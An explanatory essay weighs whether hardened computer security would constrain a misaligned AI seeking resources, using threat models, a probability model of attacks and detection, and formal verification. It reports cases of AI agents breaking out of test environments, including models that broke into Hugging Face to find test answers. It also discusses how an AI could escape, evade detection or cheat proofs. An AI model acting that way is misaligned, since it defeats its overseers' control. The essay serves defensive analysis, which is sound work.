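# Would hardened computer security constrain a misaligned AI?

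## The claim and the premises it rests on

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. People who worry about such systems disagree about how much ordinary computer security could constrain one. Some researchers argue that because an AI acts on the world mostly through computers, its quickest route to more power would be to break into other people's. They think much of the danger would shrink if defenders made this hard enough through hardening, which means changing software, networks and procedures so that fewer attacks on them succeed. Others reply that a capable AI could fool or recruit people, buy or earn most of what it needs, or be too good an attacker for any defence to stop.

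### Why a misaligned AI might seek resources

Many researchers expect a misaligned AI to seek resources whatever its goals are, because resources help with almost any goal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine whose task is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with even that task. Money and computing power help in the same way. However, an AI with a simple, easily met goal gains little from extra resources, while one with an ambitious goal and little supervision may gain a lot.

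Compute, the chips on which AI models run, matters most directly. A model is a large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. With more chips, an AI could run more copies of itself or try to train a stronger successor. Money buys chips and human labour, and control of a power grid gives leverage over everyone who depends on it. In the catastrophic case described in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, an agent escapes its developer's control and accumulates compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure in ways that lead to significant harm.

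*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes several routes to such things. An AI could steal cryptocurrency and bank deposits, as North Korea already does on a scale of billions, or copy its weights to poorly monitored data centres. It could also hire people or play states off against one another. The thefts require a break-in but hiring does not, and much of the dispute over hardening is about how those two kinds of route compare. A security argument can start from the paper's claim that an AI with an unintended goal need not be a problem as long as people have enough power to stop the harmful things it attempts.

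METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, presenting the findings, gave more compute as an example of what such agents might seek. The report is an outside judgment based on unusual but limited access, since the companies could redact material or leave the exercise silently.

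### The security terms, in one company

Take a freight company with two hundred employees. Customers track parcels on its public website, and staff log in from home. Behind these, the company has a payroll server and an account with a cloud provider, from which it rents computing by the hour.

A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. For example, the website might mishandle some requests and return records it should withhold. The US standards agency NIST also includes weak procedures and internal controls in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones would qualify. Once defenders know of a software flaw, they can usually patch it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the defender does not yet know about, so no patch exists. NIST's entry *zero day attack* also covers flaws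 in hardware and in firmware, the low-level code inside devices.

The company's attack surface includes its website, remote login, mail system and office printer, as well as the people who answer the phone. The term covers every point where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it (NIST, *attack surface*). An intruder who takes over the web server gains a foothold, meaning initial access to a network from which to seek more. How useful the foothold is depends on what the web server is allowed to do. Each person or program should have only the access its task needs, a principle called least privilege (NIST, *least privilege*). The tracking page needs to read parcel locations. If its login cannot open payroll or start machines on the cloud account, the intruder must find another flaw to do either.

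The company might also put payroll on a separate network, require a physical key as well as a password, and set an alert for unusual cloud bills. Defence in depth means using several barriers in a row, so that one failure does not give the attacker everything. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Glossary* explains that an attack has to get through every layer, so a single layer can stop it.

In a LessWrong discussion, *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?* (2022), a commenter with about 25 years of full-time security work explained that practitioners use the phrase for two different things. IT departments mostly mean barriers that delay an intruder, who has to explore and plan again after passing each one, which gives defenders more time to notice. Software developers can mean redundant mechanisms that are each meant to stop the attacker completely, so that if one has a bug, the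 other still works. The commenter added that every compartment has its own attack surface and that compromising one exposes the next. An attacker looks for a route through the compartments and can go around any that can't be broken into.

### Where the claim comes from

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) already contained the core of the claim. Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, and hacking was one. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists its uses as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. Bostrom's list also included social manipulation and economic productivity, the other routes that critics of hardening point to.

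Security reached the machine learning research agenda in 2021, when Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt gave it a section in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They worried that attackers may gain control of an AI system by exploiting the ordinary software it runs alongside, and that machine learning might make attacks cheaper, faster and stealthier. They reasoned that security works largely by raising attackers' costs, which stops working if attackers acquire many options that take almost no effort. They therefore asked for clearly defensive research, such as detecting intruders, finding flaws in code and patching them automatically. The section is about malicious people with better tools and does not discuss an AI that attacks for its own ends.

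Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) made the claim a year later, in the fifth post of a sequence called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They covered much of the same ground as the paper, but for readers interested in existential risk, which they thought the paper's academic audience would not have been ready to discuss in full. They called cyberattacks "one of the fastest and most potent ways" for a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to influence the world, but they gave this only one sentence and did not argue for it. Most of their case rests on other risks: outsiders might hack an aligned AI and turn it to other ends, thieves might spread powerful models, and attacks on power grids might push great powers towards war. They rated the area two out of three for importance and gave it full marks for neglectedness and tractability.

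They also listed criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them. One was that funders should explore the area before committing much money, and should strongly discourage work that improves attacks. Another was that the case may lean too heavily on the assumption that an AI is much less safe in the wrong hands. The most relevant here was that developers may need to secure particular AI models against theft, while better security in general is of no use. This has some force against the worries about theft and war, but it doesn't address the case in which the AI is the attacker, because then the security of the victims' computers matters as well as the developer's.

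In the 2022 discussion, Darmani, a LessWrong user with a doctorate in computer science outside AI, asked how much AI risk would fall if engineers brought the vulnerabilities in important applications close to zero and replaced most old software, including the code in embedded devices. Darmani thought extremely secure systems were feasible, citing programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and asked respondents to assume so. Many instead argued about cost and feasibility. One who did answer the question said that any hope of containing an unaligned AI requires vastly better security, but that such security would not be enough.

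The attacker in these texts was hypothetical, and the 2021 agenda described the severity of AI-driven attacks as speculative. In July 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that most AI systems, not only the most advanced, can carry out cyberattacks automatically, though all of them do better when skilled people use them. Defence planning has been slower to adjust. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), it concentrates on states and other human adversaries and overlooks the possibility of a powerful AI that directs itself.

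### The argument in five premises

Accounts of AI catastrophe often leave the middle steps vague. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes this complaint about AI safety researchers, who in its view show that disaster is conceivable without offering guidance anyone could act on. The case for hardening is easier to test with its steps written out:

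1. A misaligned AI needs resources that nobody gave it.
2. Breaking into computers is a main way for it to get them.
3. Hardening can make break-ins fail, or cost much more, even against that attacker.
4. Other routes do not make up for the loss.
5. The loss, or the delay it causes, lowers the chance of catastrophe.

Only premise 3 is about computer security. Darmani grants it outright in a thought experiment, but the conclusion is still open because the other four premises concern the AI's situation and the world around it.

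Premise 4 is easy to underrate. An AI with several routes open will take the best one, so closing that route deprives it only of the difference between that route and the next best. How much hardening achieves depends on the size of this difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that break-ins would bring in enough compute for ten thousand copies of the AI within a month. Perfect security would remove a tenth of that compute if renting chips could support nine thousand copies, but nearly all of it if renting could support only a hundred. One route can also make another more productive (stolen money pays for rented chips), in which case stopping the theft deprives the AI of more than the difference between the two routes.

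### Three scopes of hardening

How believable premise 3 is depends on which computers the defenders are supposed to harden.

The narrowest scope is the AI developer's own systems: the servers that hold the weights, the test environments and the accounts that AI agents use at work. Hardening them can keep thieves out and keep an AI from copying itself out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that developers may eventually have to match or exceed the security of the best government agencies. One person who replied to Darmani thought all the interesting work was in confined settings like these, and that nobody is close to making the whole internet secure against a superintelligence. He or she gave the example of a prototype, less capable than a human, that breaks out of a test environment. If it had stayed inside, the developer would have detected the misalignment and could have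 used the time that remained.

A wider scope adds a few critical targets. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss may debilitate security, the economy or public health. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* lists the electrical grid, water treatment, air traffic control, ports and military systems among those that rely on vulnerable computers. These are useful targets for an attacker who wants to do damage. For an AI seeking resources, the critical targets would include cloud providers and banks, since a water plant has little compute to steal.

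Premise 3 is weakest at the widest scope, computers in general. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that spend very little on security because they assume that nobody has much reason to attack them. That assumption fails because AI makes each attack cheaper. AI also lets attackers exploit new flaws sooner. Even if these organisations matched today's best defenders, they would still need faster repairs and more resilient software.

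How these scopes compare depends heavily on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants chips or money can get them from many different targets. Criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and they do not much care whose. An AI seeking compute could likewise skip the well-defended computers and use the rest, so hardening half of the world's computers might achieve much less than half the benefit. The 25-year veteran told Darmani that attackers go for the weakest target that serves their purpose, so everything would need hardening before a very capable adversary appeared. But a particular power grid or set of model weights has no substitute elsewhere, so defending it helps even while most other computers remain weak.

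### Which premise each objection attacks

The most radical objection is to premise 1. People may hand AI systems more and more authority because the systems are useful, and an AI that already runs things has little left to steal. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes this path alongside violent ones. Others object that an AI could rent compute, earn money or hire workers. They accept that it needs resources, but doubt that break-ins are a main source of them (premise 2) or that losing what break-ins provide would matter much (premise 4).

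Deceived employees and willing insiders count mainly against premise 4, because they can let an attacker in without any software being broken. They also count against premise 3 where the hardening consists of procedures that people have to follow. Those who expect a superhuman attacker to defeat any defence also dispute premise 3, as do those who think defenders will patch too slowly even with AI of their own. A more modest objection to premise 3 is that a proof about a program does not cover faults in the hardware it runs on, which Darmani conceded.

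One objection to premise 5 is that hardening only delays a misaligned AI. The answer to Darmani that favoured confined settings held that security only ever helps by causing delay, which makes its value depend on what people do with the extra time. Another respondent, more dismissive of hardening, argued that a godlike superintelligence would win regardless, as would an AI as good at break-ins as the rest of humanity combined, and that anything weaker is probably not lethal without human help. If so, hardening would not change the outcome for any AI.

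A third respondent described a misaligned AI that hardened security might constrain. It is superhuman with code and language but well behind people in robotics and other physical work. Cyberattack would be its strongest option, and its physical skills would improve slowly because real-world experiments take time and materials. Strong defences would then remove its main advantage during the years when it had no good replacement.

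## What "constrain" can mean, and for which AI systems

A defence can constrain an AI even if the AI eventually gets past it. Getting past it may use more compute than the AI gains, or take so long that someone notices. People who argue about hardening often have different effects in mind, and they also picture very different AI systems, from a prototype in a test environment to a superintelligence.

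### Five effects of a defence

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide to building systems that keep working under attack, defines more than a dozen effects that a defence can have, of which five matter most here. Suppose an AI attacks the freight company described earlier to start machines on the company's cloud account.

- The defence can stop the attack. If the company switches off a remote connection that nobody uses, no attack can come through it.
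- It can raise the cost. The AI still gets in, but only by spending more compute or by using up a zero-day that it was saving for a better target.
- It can delay the attack, so that the AI gets in later than it planned.
- It can make the attack visible, which gives people a chance to respond.
- It can limit how far the attack spreads, which is what least privilege does.

These effects are easy to confuse. Researchers at the think tank RAND suggested that many existing safeguards on information might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. They listed air gaps, which leave a computer unconnected to any outside network, among the promising ones. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their paper, objects that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, already crossed an air gap. Stuxnet is good evidence against the claim that air gaps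 stop every attacker, but not against the claim that they make attacks harder, since most experts attribute it to two governments working together.

How much it helps to make attacks more expensive depends on the attacker's other options. The security veteran in the 2022 LessWrong discussion thought that skilled testers hired to break into a large organisation would almost always succeed, given reasonable time. In the veteran's view, a decade or two of better security had made break-ins more expensive but hardly less likely to succeed, and the extra expense mostly sends attackers to another victim. That protects the freight company but hardly slows an AI that could use anyone's computers just as well.

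Detecting an attack helps only if the defender then responds effectively. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated networks. In one exercise, the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. In another, the defender detected the attack early but saved no machines, partly because it never changed the network's passwords. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated defence, identifies human judgment as the usual bottleneck, because software raises alerts around the clock but analysts still have to decide which ones are real and how to respond.

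Defenders may also detect an attack without knowing who is behind it, in which case they can block the attacker but cannot have it switched off. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by an AI agent. It did not at first know which model was driving the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Attribution also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants recommended a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

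Limiting an AI's spread matters because the options for countering it become drastic once it is running on computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue AI.

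### A model of repeated attempts

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose an attack needs k steps in a row, and the AI succeeds at each independently with probability p. One attempt then succeeds with probability q = p^k. After a failed attempt, the defenders catch the AI with probability d, which ends the campaign. Otherwise, the AI tries again.

Each attempt can therefore end in success, with chance q, or in capture, with chance (1 − q)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI is back where it started. Unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, so the chance of success before capture is the share of success among the two endings that count:

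q / (q + (1 − q)d)

The numbers below are invented, but they show what matters.

| Steps (k) | Chance per step (p) | One attempt succeeds (q) | Success before capture, d = 1% | Success before capture, d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 61% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.024% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 97% | 77% |

With six steps and even odds at each, an attempt works only once in 64 tries. The AI still has a 61% chance of getting in eventually, because the defenders catch only one failure in a hundred. That chance depends roughly on how q, the chance that an attempt works, compares with d, the chance that a failure is caught. Halving p, the chance of passing each step, divides q by 64 and brings the 61% down to 2.4%. Catching ten times as many failures divides the AI's odds by ten and brings the 61% down to 14%. Modest improvements to every barrier can therefore lower the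 AI's chances more than a large improvement in detection.

But without any detection (d = 0), barriers only delay the AI, which eventually succeeds however small q is. At p = 0.25, it needs 4,096 attempts on average. A single attacker making one attempt a day would take about eleven years, but a thousand copies working at once would take four or five days. Delay is therefore much less useful against software than against people. Axios reported that the agent that broke into Hugging Face executed tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

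The last row of the table covers a shared flaw. All six barriers may depend on the same software, such as one operating system, and a zero-day in it could let an AI past all of them. The six steps then become one, and the AI's chance of success rises from 2.4% to 97%. A defender therefore learns little from counting layers until it is clear that they can fail separately. NIST describes one remedy, which is to run different operating systems and browsers in different places so that malware written for one of them compromises only some of the machines.

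### Where the model goes wrong

Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their chances of success can give a result that is too high or too low. Data on AI agents' ordinary work gives the multiplication some support. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on longer tasks fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. If that chance is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In 2026 Ord withdrew this hypothesis and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data cannot establish whether they do, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as declining rates.

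A mixture of easy and hard targets also affects how often attacks succeed. Suppose p is 0.75 at half of all companies and 0.25 at the other half. The average is still 0.5, but an attack on a random company succeeds 8.9% of the time instead of 1.6%, and nearly all of the successes are at the weaker companies. An AI that can identify the weaker companies and attacks one of them succeeds about 18% of the time.

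How much an AI gains from having many targets also depends on what happens when it is caught. If a company that catches it can only block it, an AI with a 2.4% chance of getting into each company has about a 91% chance of getting into at least one by running separate campaigns against a hundred. If the first company to catch it can get it switched off everywhere, the chance stays at 2.4%. It therefore matters a lot whether victims can trace an attack to its source and whether someone there can shut the AI down.

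An attacker can learn between attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack by people using AI. The models also require every step to succeed and count the number of attempts separately. Murray and colleagues concede that an attacker who has found one way of moving through a network may reuse it, which makes later moves more likely to succeed. If an AI at p = 0.25 learns to pass three of the six barriers every time, its chance of success before capture rises from 2.4% to 61%.

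Without such learning, repetition may help an AI less than the calculation suggests. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60%. In the extreme case, where an AI can break into a given company either always or never, trying again is useless and the 61% falls to 1.6%. Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. One AI model in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) completed 76% of short tasks. If steps were independent, it would have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long. It completed 22%, probably because agents tend to persist in an error once they have made it.

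The weakest part of the calculation is probably d. A careful attacker can choose quiet methods, so defenders may be least likely to see the attempts that matter most. Even agents that are not especially careful can go unnoticed for a while. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* dates this activity to 25–28 July, but the alert came only on the 28th, from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the test. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but a single number for detection doesn't capture the days of delay before it.

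### Is the useful range empty?

Hardening helps against an AI only if it would otherwise be dangerous and the defences can stop or at least hinder it. The LessWrong respondent who thought that weaker AI probably wouldn't be lethal and that stronger AI would be unstoppable was in effect denying that any AI meets both conditions.

The calculation gives this objection some support. With six steps and d = 1%, the AI's chance of success before capture rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from about 0.32 to 0.66. Defences work partly in this range, but an AI that improves quickly might cross it from one version to the next.

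However, the objection applies only to the level of security that people will deploy everywhere, and a cloud provider or an AI developer could go well beyond that. It also assumes that a weaker AI's danger is fixed. An AI that is too weak to do great harm today might become strong enough with stolen compute, in which case stopping the theft would matter.

The objection also has the problem of ranking AI systems on a single scale, when their abilities are uneven. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) described AI in April 2026 as racing ahead in mathematics and programming but still struggling in other areas. The respondent who imagined an AI superhuman at coding but weak at physical work relied on this unevenness, since blocking such an AI from acting through computers would leave it few other ways to act.

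This reply assumes that the defences would be impenetrable, but the imagined AI is strongest at the kind of attack they would have to stop. If no defence holds against a superhuman attacker, as some researchers believe, strong barriers will not close off this route. Defences that only expose the AI or slow it down could still help. An AI that cannot maintain power stations or replace broken chips depends on people to keep its hardware running, and they can switch it off if they find out in time. Such defences therefore threaten it more than they would threaten an AI with its own robots and factories.

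Uneven abilities can also make hardening less useful. An AI that was mediocre at break-ins but very good at persuasion would lose little to hardened software, and one with money could hire people to do the physical work it cannot do. So the range in which hardening is useful is probably not empty, but its width depends on an AI's particular mix of abilities, and general intelligence is a poor guide to it.

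### What bought time is good for

The respondent who favoured work on confined settings claimed that security only ever delays a misaligned AI. In the calculation, this is exactly true when d is zero. With some detection, the defenders may catch the AI and end its campaign for good. Over the longer run, though, the claim is still mostly right, because a developer that shuts down one misaligned AI will usually build another, and the danger returns if nobody has learned how to make the next one safer.

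*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) similarly presents containment, or keeping an AI inside a closed environment, as a temporary measure that lets developers test and build systems with more robust safety properties, such as learning human values or accepting correction. The time needed depends on the use. An hour can be enough to isolate a few machines, but finding out why an AI misbehaved may take weeks, and replacing old software across an economy would take years.

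The respondent gave two scenarios in which the time would matter. In one, the leading developer comes close to a dangerous level of ability and pauses to work on alignment. A thief then steals the source code and launches the unfinished AI. Good security would keep the thief from cutting the pause short.

The other is the prototype that breaks out of a test environment before anyone has found its misalignment. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, explain why ordinary caution may not prevent this. Developers learn about an AI's abilities and motives mainly by testing it, but a test that would show whether the AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe. Their example is an AI that learns to play a Super Mario game to maximize its score. It finds bugs in the game, as human players have done, and uses them to reach the computer running the game, where it can get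 even higher scores. It breaks out only because doing so improves its score.

One proposal combines defence in depth with intrusion detection, so that developers can notice the AI breaking through one layer and shut it down before it gets through the next. This requires enough layers that fail independently, and a good chance of catching the AI before it gets through the last one.

A similar real case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that models it was testing, including an internal research prototype, had left a test environment with no direct internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, much the same motive as in the Mario example. The barriers failed, but security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and brought in METR and the safety organisation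 Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour.

At OpenAI, the break-out exposed the problem while there was still time to act on it. This is somewhat encouraging, but OpenAI says the models were fixed on a narrow testing goal, so the case is weak evidence about an AI that breaks out to hide and gather resources.

Security measures that delay a misaligned AI also burden its developers. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls while it waited for patches. Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden developers, and worry that competitive projects would find the heaviest ones too burdensome to adopt. For instance, limiting an AI to multiple-choice answers makes it harder for the AI to persuade people to release it, but also makes it much less useful. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that the repeated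 security reviews RAND calls for may take years, which is far too long if AI improves quickly. In that case, only hardening finished beforehand will delay a misaligned AI.

### Could hardening make things worse?

The respondent who thought the useful range was empty also worried that widespread good security would rule out any pivotal act that relied on breaking into computers. AI safety researchers use "pivotal act" to mean a single decisive step that prevents a catastrophe. For example, a group of people might use a limited AI to disable somebody else's dangerous AI project. A weaker AI that cannot act without people may also be easier to keep aligned, so hardening could stop the safer systems from hacking while the more dangerous ones still could.

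The calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose one attacker passes each barrier with chance 0.5 and another with chance 0.9, again with d = 1%. Going from six barriers to twelve cuts the weaker attacker's chance of success before capture from 61% to 2.4%, but the stronger one's only from 99% to 98%. If the weaker attacker is a well-meaning group and the stronger one is a misaligned AI, the extra barriers mostly stop the group and barely hinder the AI.

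However, leaving everyone's computers vulnerable also helps today's weaker attackers, who are mostly criminals and hostile states. It also helps any misaligned AI that is still weak, the kind that hardening has the best chance of stopping. The group would also need good judgment about whom to attack and enough control to keep the operation within bounds. Neither is easy. The Morris worm of 1988, for example, spread far beyond what its author had intended. The respondent's own example of a pivotal act, which they called somewhat dystopian, was AI that reads or hears nearly everything people write and say and flags dangerous research to human operators. A government could attempt this by law, without breaking into any computers.

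Defenders who have the owner's permission don't need to break in either. The worry is more serious when a rogue AI has spread to computers whose owners refuse to help or can't be found. The specialised tools that Vermeer considers might then have to break in, and hardening would make that more difficult. But an AI that could take over those machines could probably also patch them to keep others out, so the flaws people had left open for an emergency might be gone by the time anyone needed them.

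## What hardening consists of and what its guarantees rest on

Premise 3 is that hardening can make break-ins fail or make them much harder. How far this is true depends on which measures defenders choose, because each blocks some attacks and leaves others open. Most measures lower an attacker's chances by an amount nobody can state exactly. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can rule out some attacks, but only under conditions that an attacker may be able to violate.

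### Removing flaws

Patching removes a known vulnerability from every computer that installs the fix, but it does nothing about zero-days. Attackers can still exploit a known flaw on any computer that hasn't been patched. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about 12%. The true share is probably higher, since maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what was wrong.

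Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust and Go make most memory errors impossible, or stop the program when one occurs. In older languages such as C, a small counting error can make a program read or overwrite memory outside the space meant for its data, and an attacker can often use this to take control. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors. Microsoft and Google have reported roughly that share for their own products, which contain a lot of C and C++, so the figure is probably too high for software in general.

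Memory safety does not prevent logic bugs, which break the implicit rules that a program should follow. For example, the freight company's website might show a parcel's record to customers who have nothing to do with the parcel. Logic bugs are harder to find than memory errors because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding them with language models, of which the simplest worked best.

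### Limiting what an intruder can reach

A sandbox restricts a program to a few files and system functions. Web browsers run code from web pages in a sandbox, so a flaw in the part of the browser that displays images shouldn't expose the rest of the computer. But the sandbox is also software, and it usually relies on the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and decides what other programs may do. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the kernel can often use it to escape the sandbox.

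Network segmentation puts similar barriers between machines. If the freight company's firewall lets the web server contact only the parcel database, an intruder on the web server can't reach payroll directly. The intruder can still use the permitted connection to the database, and the firewall is itself a computer with flaws. The security veteran in the 2022 LessWrong discussion thought firewalls had a very bad record of withstanding attacks.

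Least privilege limits what an intruder can do with a captured account, but it can't remove access that the account needs for its work. An attacker who wants the contents of a database and takes over the database program can read them without becoming the machine's administrator. Permissions also have to be reviewed regularly, because people who change jobs tend to keep their old ones.

Hardware login keys make stolen passwords much less useful. Each key is a small device that holds a secret and never reveals it. At each login, the website sends a new challenge, and the key signs an answer that works only for that site's real address. A fake login page can still collect a password, but it gets no usable signature. In 2022 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that three of its employees had typed their passwords into such a page and that hardware keys had kept the attackers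 out. The keys don't help if an attacker controls a computer where an employee has already logged in. They also don't protect the many accounts used by programs, which log in with stored secrets because nobody is there to touch a key. An AI agent working inside a company would often come across such accounts.

An air gap blocks every attack that needs a network, but people still carry things such as updates, data and spare parts across it. Stuxnet probably got into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz on removable drives. Its makers could not steer it once it was inside, so they had to build in everything it would need, including detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. An AI would have less trouble with this if the isolated machines had enough chips to run a copy of it, since the copy could make its own decisions.

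The targets that matter most to an AI seeking resources can rarely disconnect from outside networks. Cloud providers sell access over the internet, banks exchange payments, and AI developers have to serve their models to customers.

### How a proof covers every input

A toy example shows what formal verification adds. Suppose the freight company wants a program that keeps its cloud bill within a monthly budget of L dollars. The program stores a running total, s, which starts at zero. When someone requests a machine that costs r dollars, the program checks whether s + r is at most L. If it is, the program approves the request and sets s to s + r. Otherwise, it refuses the request and leaves s unchanged.

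The specification is one sentence: however many requests arrive, and whatever they cost, the approved ones never add up to more than L.

Testing can't establish this. If r is a 64-bit number, the first request alone has about 18 quintillion possible values, and trying a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years. A proof needs three steps:

1. At the start, the program has approved nothing and s = 0, so s is the sum of the approved requests and is at most L.
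2. Suppose this is true before some request. If the program approves the request, the new total is s + r, which the program has just found to be at most L. If it refuses, neither the total nor the list of approved requests changes. Either way, the statement is still true afterwards.
3. The statement is therefore true after one request, which makes it true after two, and so on for any number.

None of these steps depends on a particular value of r. The program can do only two things with a request, and the proof covers both, so it holds for every input.

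Proofs about real software can run to thousands or millions of steps, too many for people to check by hand. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so it matters little who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an unusually good task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

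### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that everything else depends on). It has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof establishes that this code does exactly what the specification requires for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Engineers needed about two person-years to build seL4 and twenty to verify it (Lim, Tu et al., *Pre-QED*, 2026). At that rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel would take tens of thousands of person-years.

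The result has held up well against human attackers. In a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, professional hackers started with control of one compartment on a helicopter's seL4-based computer and could not break out of that compartment.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, in work Anthropic did with the verification company Theorem.

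The project did not write a specification for each library. It used tests that developers already had. Many developers test their libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding in huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether anything crashes. A small program called a harness passes each input to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into proofs:

1. They compiled each library and its harness into one program, and for C and C++ code added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
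2. Software combined this program with a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and generated the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, typically about 600,000 lines long, in Rocq, a language for formal proofs. Rocq's checker then verified it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version.

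This uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. An AI could have cheated at step 4 by rewriting a library so that it did nothing and therefore never crashed. To discourage this, the project penalised patches and audited all of them.

The guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 harnesses that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor, a type that few servers use. The libraries may have other bugs.

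Lim and colleagues constructed a small library to show how such a bug could survive. Other programs use it to open a block of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The library is supposed to stop each read at the end of the block, but it compares the requested length with the size of the whole block and ignores how much has already been read. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte block, only 24 are left, so a second read of 40 runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof succeeds and is correct, but an ordinary program that reads twice can still trigger the bug.

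One proposed remedy is to use harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls. Its proponents have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge, because the proofs are much harder when the number of calls has no limit.

### What a proof takes for granted

The budget program could fail even though its proof is correct. One reason is that the specification may not express what the company wanted. A program that refuses every request would meet the specification. So would one that accepts a request costing minus 500 dollars, which lowers the running total and lets the program approve machines the company can't afford.

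AI systems make mistakes like this when they write specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification firm, give an example from a test of AI models that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The testers gave one model a deliberately false statement, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

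The mathematical model may also differ from the real machine. The budget proof treats s and r as ordinary numbers, but a program that stores them in 32 bits can't represent very large ones. A big enough sum would wrap round to a small number and pass the check. Accurate models of a processor include this wraparound, but they usually leave out the physics of the chips.

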